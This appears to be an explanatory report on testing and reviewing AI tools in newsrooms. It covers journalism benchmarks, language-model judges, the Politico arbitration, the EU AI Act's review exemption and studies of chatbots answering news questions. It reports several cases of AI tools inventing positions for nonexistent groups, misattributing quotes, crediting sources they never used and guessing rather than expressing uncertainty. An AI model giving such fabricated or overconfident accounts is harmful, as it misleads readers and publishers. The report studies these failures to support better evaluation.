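AI companies' tests can reward behaviour that a newsroom would want to prevent. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) cites OpenAI researchers who found that multiple-choice tests encourage models to guess, because declining to answer earns no points; an editor would usually prefer no answer to a wrong one. CJR recommends that newsrooms design "fail tests" around the tasks they care about most.

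### The Northwestern workshop

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a day-long workshop that researchers at Northwestern University held to find out what a benchmark for journalism would need. The 23 participants included reporters, editors, engineers, managers and journalism academics in the United States, chosen for their experience with generative AI in news.

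The organisers drew on a survey and earlier research to choose six use cases: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, converting content to other formats, background research and fact-checking. They also chose six values: accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity or bias, and timeliness. Groups of three or four people spent 90 minutes on a use case or a value. The groups working on a value discussed how it appeared in their work, how an AI system might violate it and how they would test for violations.

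Participants wanted different measures for the same task depending on who would use the result. They cared about length and engagement in summaries for readers, but more about bias and source attribution in summaries for reporters. Some thought internal tools could be less accurate than tools whose output the newsroom publishes. That is reasonable if a reporter checks the output, but a reporter cannot check a document that the search tool failed to find. A speaker quoted in Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* also holds reader-facing tools to a higher standard, and wants testers to try to break them before release.

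The groups could not agree on a single ground truth, the set of correct answers used to score a model. Newsrooms and individual reporters write summaries differently, and participants asked whether an editor, the legal team or the audience should count as the expert. A lawyer might want "allegedly" in every sentence of a court summary, while an editor might want it once. Some participants doubted that a model could meet certain values, since nobody fully understands how it reaches an answer.

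Participants also disagreed about test data. They were more comfortable using their newsrooms' internal material, which reflects their actual work. If they published it, AI companies could train on it, and later models might score well because the answers were in their training data. But outsiders could not check the results if the material stayed private. Building a good data set also takes staff time, which participants said their organisations lacked.

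Because of these differences, participants disagreed about what to build. Some wanted a standard benchmark that would put pressure on developers and help newsrooms decide whether to adopt a new model. Many others preferred a "cookbook" of instructions that each newsroom could adapt to its own work. Li and colleagues worked from observers' notes instead of recordings and give no count for either side. The case for a cookbook seems stronger for values such as objectivity, on which newsrooms differ, than for routine tasks such as reading a date from a document.

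### The prototype notebooks

The researchers then built a prototype cookbook of three notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code the user can run and edit. Each notebook starts from a published investigation and its data. The investigations are MuckRock's into federal agencies' use of AI in handling freedom of information requests, The Markup's into banned goods sold on Amazon, and The Washington Post's into reports of unwanted sexual behaviour on six apps.

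Each notebook explains the data, gives a model a prompt to extract information and scores the results. It also estimates the cost of running the test. Users can change the prompt or the list of models without touching the rest of the code. These are some of the accuracy scores for the MuckRock story:

| Model | Year | Agency | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 69.1% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.3% | 70.6% | 71.1% |
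| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.2% | 65.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Claude was best at finding the year and worst at identifying the agency, so an overall average would be a poor basis for choosing a model. None of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, identified agencies well enough for a reporter to use the results unchecked.

The notebooks cover only information extraction and mainly test accuracy. When the researchers asked workshop participants for internal data on other tasks, such as summarising, some agreed to share it for research, but no organisation would release it publicly. At a later webinar, attendees pointed out that the notebooks rely on data from finished stories, while reporters need to know whether a tool works when they are still reporting.

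### Journalism benchmarks in 2026

Several shared benchmarks now exist. *Reading the News* (2026) describes BonEval, a Swedish benchmark with six tasks, including writing a headline from the rest of an article. Published journalism can easily supply thousands of test examples. But if the published headline serves as the correct answer, a model could lose marks for writing a better one.

In *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) tested whether models could identify the sources in 43 news articles, in which trained students had marked 645 statements that came from sources. Only three of the 13 model versions found at least 80% of these statements, the researchers' rough minimum for practical use. The models identified sources' job titles well (80% to 89%) but were much worse at finding the text that explained why a source was in the story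 (28% to 56%). Some also missed attributions such as "Several of them said". A newsroom that used these models to check whom it quotes could therefore undercount people without an official position.

The benchmark closest to an editorial code is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation Forum AI. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals defined its standards for source quality, factuality and neutrality. Other specialists applied the standards to AI responses, and the team adjusted AI judges until their verdicts were similar to the specialists'. In May 2026 the team tested four models with web search on 3,135 prompts about politics.

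| Model | Neutral responses | Responses with no false claims | Average source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 |

Claude cited the best sources but gave far more responses containing false claims than GPT-5.5, so good citations are weak evidence of accuracy. A newsroom that relies on these scores also accepts the editorial decisions behind them. For example, the source standard classes Al Jazeera and Russia's RT as state-controlled, but not the BBC. Forum AI keeps its full neutrality flowcharts private, so an editor cannot check whether they match the newsroom's idea of due impartiality.

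### Language models as judges

NewsBench uses language models as judges because experts are too expensive for regular testing. A judge model receives an output and the rules, and returns a verdict or a score. Before relying on it, a newsroom needs to know how well it agrees with editors, and how well the editors agree with each other. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

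The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. Wilde and colleagues used it to compare their experts. They scored the judges with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses faults or raises false alarms.

| Question | Agreement among experts (α) | Judge's match with the experts' final verdicts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
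| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Is the response neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Is the claim true? | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The experts agreed more about neutrality than about truth, probably because the flowchart had already settled many of the hard questions about neutrality. Their disagreements about truth were mostly over how strictly to judge a claim, such as whether the evidence justified the word "most" in "most states".

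The factuality judge tended to reject claims that experts accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 such cases and found that the judge was right, or had a reasonable point, in 60% of them. But even rare false alarms add up over a long response. Claude's responses contained 17 claims on average. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, the chance that it would fail a completely accurate response of that length is:

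1 − 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 0.29

Some of Claude's apparent failures may therefore be the judge's mistakes. The factuality judge also ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 ranked first for factuality. That model may be the most accurate of the four, but a judge from another company would be a useful check.

Agreement also depends on the criterion. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of 320 news summaries by two open models, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, with ratings by experts. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, relevance and consistency with the article, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. All the summaries were in lower case, and the models' instructions asked for text without formatting problems, so the models may have penalised the lower case while the experts ignored it. A newsroom's editors would discover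 such a difference only by marking some summaries themselves.

### How many outputs to check

Suppose editors check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 1% of a system's summaries contained serious errors, a sample of 300 would have just under a 5% chance of containing none. Editors who find no errors in 300 summaries can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A system that produces 1,000 summaries a day could still make ten serious errors a day. For any large sample without errors, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries checked. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, or one error a day, the editors would need to check about 3,000 summaries and find no errors. If they found one, they would need about 4,700 in total.

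At five minutes per summary, checking 300 takes 25 hours and checking 3,000 takes 250. A judge model could do most of the checking, but its mistakes weaken the result. If it catches only three-quarters of serious errors, 300 summaries without a warning are consistent with a true rate of serious errors as high as about 1.3%.

The AI judge also needs to be tested on enough samples. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) checked GPT-4o against human ratings on 15 samples before using it to judge whole test sets. A judge that gave the right verdict on all 15 could still be wrong up to 18% of the time.

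The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and represent normal use. Ten summaries of each of 30 articles reveal less than one summary of each of 300 articles, because one confusing article can cause several errors. Deliberately difficult cases, such as a story about two defendants with the same surname, find rare faults faster than a random sample, which might never include such a case. But they don't give an estimate of the everyday error rate, so editors need both kinds of case and should report the results separately.

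### Why a passed test expires

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and settings. When the vendor updates the model, earlier results describe a system the newsroom no longer uses, even if they cover 3,000 samples without an error. The new model may be better overall but worse at the newsroom's task. In tests by Vincent and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 80.0% of sourced statements, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, found 76.8%. GPT-4.1 found 78.5% and GPT-5 found 73.7%, although the researchers had turned reasoning off, which may have lowered GPT-5's score.

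A new model can also improve at one task and get worse at a similar one. CJR found GPT-5 slightly better at establishing when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at geolocating photographs, or working out where they were taken.

The most useful retest runs the old and new versions on the same cases, so that editors can read the outputs that changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. If each version fails six of 300 cases, the scores are identical, but the new version may have introduced six new faults by failing different cases. Editors can also add every error they find in published work to the test. They should keep some cases hidden from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the prompt until the system passes those cases without improving on others.

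If the judge is also a vendor's model, an update to it can change the scores even if the summariser stays the same. A newsroom can detect this by keeping a set of summaries that editors have already marked and running the judge on them first. It can also ask the vendor for a fixed model version and for advance notice of when that version will be withdrawn. The news also changes, so test cases from a quiet year in the local courts would show little about how the summariser would handle a riot with 40 defendants.

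## Can human review make up for what the design misses?

Tests cover only a sample of a system's output, so some errors will get through unless someone reads every item. The usual answer is to have an editor approve everything before it appears. The NewsGuild, a union of 27,000 American journalists, demands that "Journalists must have the final say in published work" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

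Suppose a newspaper publishes 200 stories a day, about as many as VG in Norway, and an AI tool rewrites each one for five audiences. If an editor spends two minutes on each version, the checking takes:

200 × 5 × 2 minutes = 2,000 minutes ≈ 33 hours a day

This would fill more than four editors' shifts, even at only two minutes per version. At 240 words a minute, an editor needs over three minutes to read an 800-word article and another three to read five versions of 150 words each. Of the two minutes allowed for each version, that leaves about 40 seconds to compare it with the original, ring the reporter or fix anything.

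Newsrooms already have tools that could produce this much text. The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses one built on Claude to rewrite articles for different lengths, formats and audiences, according to a union-side account that Phillips quotes in *AI, meet CBA*. A manager at a German broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that with "a thousand versions or a thousand users", journalists could not read everything. At two minutes each, reading a thousand versions of one story would take the same 33 hours.

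### What journalists delegate and what they keep

Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia, including journalists, managers, technologists and a lawyer. Most were willing to let AI change a story's form (its length, language, format and tone) but wanted to keep control of its meaning (the facts, interpretation and stance). They agreed less about who should choose which stories reach which readers. One commercial news editor called that choice "not my business" because the publisher handled distribution.

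It is hard to change a text's form without changing its meaning. A producer at a German public broadcaster compared two sentences about shopkeepers after a disturbance. "They opened their shops again" is neutral, but "they could open their shops again" suggests that something had prevented them. A model told to change only the tone might add that "could", and an editor with 40 seconds might not notice it. Shortening a text can also change its meaning by removing context that readers need to interpret a fact, as happened in the researchers' own rewriting test.

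The interviewees worried that personalised news would leave readers without a shared picture of the world, but they rarely applied that worry to the AI tools they used for their own research. Nine described problems with these tools, such as made-up facts or missing context, but mostly treated them as problems of craft. One journalist concluded that a poor draft was "obviously a prompt error". Another searched for background on a subject she had covered before and got back only her own articles. Her assistant also could not find material in Arabic about a Middle Eastern foundation.

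Once a reporter notices such a problem, she can often solve it by supplying a document or making a phone call. But repeated searches that return familiar sources also narrow the range of people and evidence in the news, and this is harder to notice because the finished article doesn't show which sources the assistant never found. Yu and colleagues contrast this narrowing with AI-generated pictures, in which a photo editor can see a stereotype.

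Journalists also do some of this research where their organisation cannot inspect it. A journalist at a public broadcaster used her own AI assistant because the approved one did not meet her needs. Another interviewee recalled a manager saying that anyone short of ideas should ask AI for a dozen questions. The editor who approves the resulting story may not know which questions came from a model or what the model was told to look for.

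### Sources that never reach the editor

To show how information can go missing, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 four research tasks on 31 October 2026. All three could search the web.

| Information wanted | Answers to the question alone | Answers with a link to the source |
|---|---|---|
| A German factory's groundwater permit, reported by the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV | GPT-6 and Claude found no figures; Gemini gave wrong ones | All three were correct |
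| A second estimate of deaths in China's June 2023 heat waves, from a study's supplement | All three gave the main findings but left out this estimate | GPT-6 was correct; Claude could not open the file; Gemini left out the estimate |
| Details of a delayed kerbside collection, from a Brisbane council Facebook post | No test without a link | GPT-6 and Claude reported that they had no access; Gemini gave an account without a source |
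| Details of a cooperation agreement, from an article on the Chinese platform WeChat | No test without a link | All three reported that they had no access |

In the first case, Gemini answered that the permit ran until 2040 and allowed the factory to extract 450,000 cubic metres of water. CORRECTIV had reported 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres a year, nearly three times as much. An editor could catch this mistake by asking where the figures came from. The other two answers are harder for an editor to catch, because a reporter who is told that no figures are available may leave the permit out of the article, and the editor then has no figure to question.

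The heat-wave case would be difficult even for a careful fact-checker. The study's main analysis estimated 1,036 excess deaths, while the analysis in the supplement estimated 1,308, about a quarter more. An article that gave only the first figure would pass a fact-check because it matched the study, but readers would not learn how much the estimate depended on the method.

Four cases cannot show how often this happens, and the researchers did not compare the assistants with an ordinary search engine. Search engines also rank some sources low, although a patient reporter can scroll down to them. AI can also widen a search. One interviewee said that journalists habitually ring the same experts and thought AI could help them find others. The cases do show that a link can make a large difference, so a reporter who finds sources independently is better placed to use these tools than one who relies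 on them to find everything.

### Does editorial authority drift to the model?

Editors may accept a model's judgement too readily even when they have the necessary evidence. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) argues that editorial authority can pass from journalists to language models without anyone deciding to transfer it. The paper defines this authority as the right to decide what to publish, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. In its account, journalists lose control over how the news is made but remain accountable for it.

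Reporters may trust a model's draft too much for several reasons, which could all affect one story. Suppose a reporter asks a model to draft a story about cuts to a bus service. People tend to overestimate how objective computers are, which is called automation bias. The model is also fluent and polite, so the reporter starts to treat it like a colleague. Its draft sounds like the newspaper, and in a newsroom that usually means an editor has already worked on the text. The reporter then assumes that the draft follows the paper's values as well as its style.

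The reporter also starts from the model's draft. If it presents the cuts as a budget problem, she is correcting that angle instead of choosing one, and starting again may feel like more work than making small changes. When she asks the model why it took this angle, she may get the plausible answer that it serves the public interest, but that may have little to do with how the model produced the draft. Fine-tuning on house style, as the BBC has done, could add to the problem by making unchecked text look even more like edited text.

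The evidence for over-reliance, meaning accepting AI output that one should have questioned, is fairly good in general but weaker for newsrooms. Sorrentino and colleagues reviewed 209 publications and ran no experiment. They cite research in which journalists adapted their work to suit an algorithm they knew was unreliable. In other research, experts who received ready-made suggestions had fewer new ideas, and explanations made people rely more on a system whether or not it was right. They also treat the spread of AI writing tools as a sign of growing over-reliance, but this is weak evidence, because a newsroom can use a tool often and still reject much of what it produces.

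The interviews by Yu and colleagues support both sides. One journalist uses ChatGPT and Claude to get a first understanding of a story, including possible angles, which is where Sorrentino and colleagues would expect journalists to lose authority. Yet she also checks the results, and sometimes gives up on the model and writes the piece herself. Another has noticed that models tend to agree, so he or she tells them to go beyond the proposed structure. But these are self-reports, and someone who defers to a model without noticing cannot report it.

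A newsroom could measure the problem by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many its editors catch, after telling some of them that a colleague wrote the drafts. The catch rate matters a great deal at scale. If 2% of 1,000 daily versions contain a serious error and editors catch 80% of them, four errors a day reach readers. If the editors come to trust the tool and catch only half, ten get through, even though the model is no worse.

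The blame may still fall on whoever approved the text. One interviewee described a journalist who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The interviewee felt sorry for her because she had been busy and stressed. A journalist at a Chinese state-affiliated organisation said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." Yu and colleagues compare this with the "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. If managers set a quota of 200 approvals a shift, they share responsibility for what the editor misses.

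### Where review works

Review works best when the reviewer knows the subject independently of the AI output. At Bergens Tidende, the reporter who wrote an article checks its AI summary before an editor does. The reporter knows what a source said in reply, or which figure took three days to confirm, and can notice if the summary leaves it out. An editor who didn't work on the article lacks that knowledge, even after reading several versions of it.

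A journalist at a German public broadcaster described using a similar process to answer audience complaints. Before asking the model to draft a reply about a disputed article on a Hungarian power station, she told it that the colleague who wrote the article was a correspondent, not an expert in reactor safety, and listed the points the reply should make. She then checked the draft against what she already knew. Because she had applied her judgement before the model wrote the reply, she had less to correct afterwards.

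When there are too many versions to read, editors can spend their time on the facts instead. Yu and colleagues recommend linking every version to a reviewed original and checking that the essential information survives. Suppose an editor takes one minute to list three essential facts for each of the 200 stories, which comes to 3.3 hours. Software then looks for those facts in the 1,000 versions, and the editor reads only versions that lack at least one. If each fact has an 80% chance of surviving, roughly what the better prompts achieved, the share of complete versions is:

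0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The editor would have to read about 490 versions, and the job would take almost 20 hours. If developers improved the tool until each fact had a 95% chance of surviving, the editor would have to read only about 140 versions, and the job would take about eight hours. These figures assume that the facts go missing independently and that the software makes no mistakes. Even so, they suggest that improving the design saves more of the editor's time than asking the editor to read faster. The editor would still need to read some of the versions that passed, because the software would not detect an invented quotation next to three correct facts.

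### The Politico arbitration

Politico, an American political news organisation, and its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, disputed whether the newsroom's standards covered AI output that no editor had reviewed. Their contract required 60 days' notice and negotiation before management introduced AI tools that would materially affect jobs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to follow Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

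The union complained about two tools. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate on the homepage. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports from Politico's journalism. Staff who tested it asked what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying for. The tool described the groups' positions on data privacy and taxes on tips, as Tani (2025) reported in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. Another report treated the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, as something that might still happen, even though Politico had broken the news of the decision to overturn it in 2022.

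Management compared the report builder to a search engine and pointed out that it was still in testing. At a hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz admitted that he would not publish some of its output as articles. But he argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its reports (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). By that argument, a company could exempt a tool from its editorial standards by not having editors review the output.

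The arbitrator ruled against Politico on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the company had launched both tools without the required notice, negotiation or human oversight. The live summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected, and the reports had "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. Judging the tools on accuracy and accountability, he concluded that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet rival human work. This account comes from the winning side, but Politico's management said it respected the decision.

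The ruling enforced a contract, so it does not bind other publishers. It also does not show how well review works, since the arbitrator found that the live summaries went out without human editing and the reports without editorial review. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, which draws on Nieman Lab's reporting of the hearing, differs on the live tool, describing it as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. If so, Politico had review in principle but designed the product to run too fast for reviewers to do their job.

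The report builder had a more basic problem because it wrote each report on request, so an editor could not approve it first unless the subscriber was willing to wait. Any political reporter would have spotted the Roe v. Wade error, but none saw the report before the subscriber did. Politico could have restricted the tool to quoting published articles, or made it decline when it found nothing about a group. In May 2026 Politico agreed to close the report builder and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

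### What counts as review under the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

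The European Commission's (2026) guidelines require a reviewer to examine the substance of the text, have relevant knowledge and, at a minimum, check the facts. It is not enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy, use another AI system as the reviewer or give cursory approval. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision therefore needs a label unless someone has reviewed the summary to this standard.

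The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off a text. A newspaper that approves an article and then has AI rewrite it for five audiences has to review the versions or label them. Many publishers producing 1,000 versions a day would presumably prefer to label them, but Yu and colleagues cite research in which disclosing AI use made news seem less credible. That gives publishers a reason to call a quick look a review. News organisations may rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption, so a record of what editors changed and rejected would be better evidence than a list of approvals.

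The law also has a gap for the most personalized news. A text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot's news summary visible only to the person who asked for it, which falls outside the rule. A version written for readers over 65 would be covered, but one written for a single reader probably would not, even though an editor is least likely to have seen it. Other parts of Article 50 still require chatbots to make clear that they are AI.

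Human review under Article 50(4) removes the need for an AI label but does not guarantee that the text is fair. The law sets no maximum error rate. An editor could check the facts in the school-lunch summary and publish it without disclosing the use of AI, even though it leaves out the caterer's denial.

### Overseeing the process

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, goes further. Its 2023 guidelines on AI in journalism call for editorial oversight of both AI output and the processes that produce it, Yu and colleagues report. For a rewriting tool, this would mean that editors approve the prompt, the list of facts the tool must preserve and the conditions under which it should stop. One review covers every version the tool writes until someone changes the prompt or the model, so the work it takes does not grow with the number of readers.

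Research tools need a different kind of check. Yu and colleagues suggest giving the same task to a journalist using conventional methods, a general AI model and an assistant customised by a reporter, then comparing the sources each finds. In the groundwater case, this comparison could have shown that two assistants missed an investigation anyone could read online. The newsroom could then tell reporters to search certain outlets themselves, or add those outlets to the approved tool.

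Yu and colleagues warn that managers could use this kind of oversight to monitor individual journalists or shift blame onto them, and strict rules might lead more reporters to use private tools that nobody reviews. Reporters also have good reason to keep some prompts private, since they may identify a confidential source. A newsroom could avoid many of these problems by testing shared assistants on invented or published stories, without collecting anyone's chat history.

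## What happens to news standards in AI assistants that newsrooms do not control?

Newsrooms can review the AI tools they run themselves, but not the answers that readers get from assistants such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. *Trust in news hits record low* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 international survey used AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points from a year earlier. In Britain, one in five people use AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

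Readers may blame the publisher for an assistant's mistakes. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, cites BBC research in which 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

### Where an editor's care gets lost

A newspaper might report that eleven children fell ill after lunch at Marsh Lane Primary School and that the chicken "may have been the cause". A week later, test results clear the chicken and the paper publishes a second story. If a parent then asks an AI assistant what made the children ill, the assistant's search may return only the first story, or a copy of it on another site. The extracts that reach the language model may lack the date or the "Opinion" label above the headline, and the model may leave out the word "may" when it repeats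 the claim about the chicken.

The EBU study contains examples of each loss. On dates, a Copilot answer to the BBC stated that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited an article from 2006. Another Copilot answer named Francis as the current pope even though it gave the date of his death, so having the right date doesn't always help.

AI assistants can misattribute information even when the source is clear. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had described a minerals deal as "balanced and fair", although the source article named the Ukrainian minister who said it. Gemini explained the causes of the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News", but none of the five links it gave went to CBC.

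Assistants often turn uncertainty into a definite answer by filling a gap. Czech law neither permits nor forbids surrogacy, but Perplexity said it was prohibited. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's site and said that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A journalist would recognise that finding no story didn't mean the broadcaster had denied it.

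Copilot presented opinion as fact when it repeated a politician's praise of NATO from a Czech Radio interview without naming him. Perplexity used a satirical Radio France column as evidence of how left-wing families react to a Tesla. Listeners would have recognised the joke from the programme, but nothing in the answer showed that the column was satire.

Many errors start before the model writes anything. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, classified 1,497 wrong chatbot answers to questions about the day's news. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had not found relevant enough material, and in 32.7% it had used a related source with different facts. One chatbot, asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, answered 10% based on an English industry site, while the BBC Hindi article behind the question had reported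 7%. Checking the answer against the chatbot's own source would not have caught the error, because the two matched.

### Can assistants identify the original article?

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tested only attribution. In February 2025 its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave an extract from each article to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%.

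The tools rarely expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 extracts, signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free equivalents but also more incorrect ones, mainly because they guessed where the free versions declined to answer.

The researchers chose only extracts for which Google listed the original among its first three results. The test therefore shows that AI tools failed at something a search engine could do, but not how much worse than Google they were in general, because the researchers had excluded every extract on which Google failed. Few readers paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, and a tool that does this badly could still give a correct account of the news.

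### Can they answer questions about the news?

In the BBC's first study of how assistants answer ordinary news questions, published in February 2025, journalists found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. The EBU then organised a larger round with 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

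They found at least one significant issue, one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%), missing context (14%) and confusion of opinion with fact (6%). An answer with every fact right could still count towards the 45% because of problems with its links, so the figure is not a rate of factual error.

Gemini also raised the overall rate considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. The other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%. Each of the four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of its answers.

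Gemini's result may partly reflect the broadcasters' wording, since each question began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible". Gemini often credited the broadcaster while linking to another site or giving no link, and evaluators noted false or uncheckable claims about sources in 54% of its answers. The EBU suggests that the instruction may have prompted this. An assistant shouldn't invent a source however someone asks, but most readers don't write such instructions, so Gemini might do better with ordinary questions.

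The results also depended on which questions were asked. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake.

A February 2026 test by Suzgun and Zou covered newer models and was not run by a publisher. Over 14 days, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in six regional services. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write their own answers, which is what readers usually want from them. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi questions, compared with at least 88.9% for every other region.

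The researchers then added a false detail to some questions about the United States and Canada. Grok 4 still answered 70% of these questions correctly, but GPT-5 answered only 19% correctly. A model could detect the false detail and still answer incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

### Can they resist propaganda?

Some false premises come from governments. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

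In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it opened with a correct answer or challenged the premise, analysed the claim accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results debunked a majority of the stories, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

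NPR used a lower standard to compare AI with ordinary search. A chatbot or AI summary failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries failed more often.

That is a good result for chatbots, although both standards are lenient. A page with one fact-check below several false stories would pass, even if the reader clicked on a false one, and so would a chatbot that repeated propaganda and expressed doubt later in its answer. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and first cautioned readers in the sixth paragraph.

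The result for summaries is less certain because summaries did not appear for every question. Bing's poor result is based on fewer than 15 of the 30 questions. Google objected that the queries were rare and that some "failed" answers gave useful context.

NPR asked all its questions in English. When it asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate audit, NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek a similar question in Mandarin, and DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support a claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

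### Do they give the same answer tomorrow?

The Tow Center put each extract to each tool only once, and a repeat might have produced a different answer. For its 2026 AI benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its team marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions covered subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, and the team marked the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

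Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current, several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

AI assistants can give different answers to the same question, which makes it hard for publishers to tell whether an error has been fixed. If an editor reports an error and gets a correct answer the next day, the company may have fixed the fault, or the answer may have varied by chance. The editor could tell which only by asking the question repeatedly before and after the complaint.

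### Has accuracy improved?

The headline figures do not form a trend, because each test measured something different.

| Test | Answers collected | Task | Who or what judged the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center | February 2025 | Identify the source of an extract | The researchers | Over 60% wrong |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Answer 30 news questions | Broadcasters' journalists | 45% with a significant issue |
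| Stanford HAI | February 2026 | Choose the right detail from the day's news | Answers drawn from BBC reports | About 5% wrong for the best models |
| NPR | July 2026 | Respond to state-backed falsehoods | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | About a quarter not fully debunked by chatbots |
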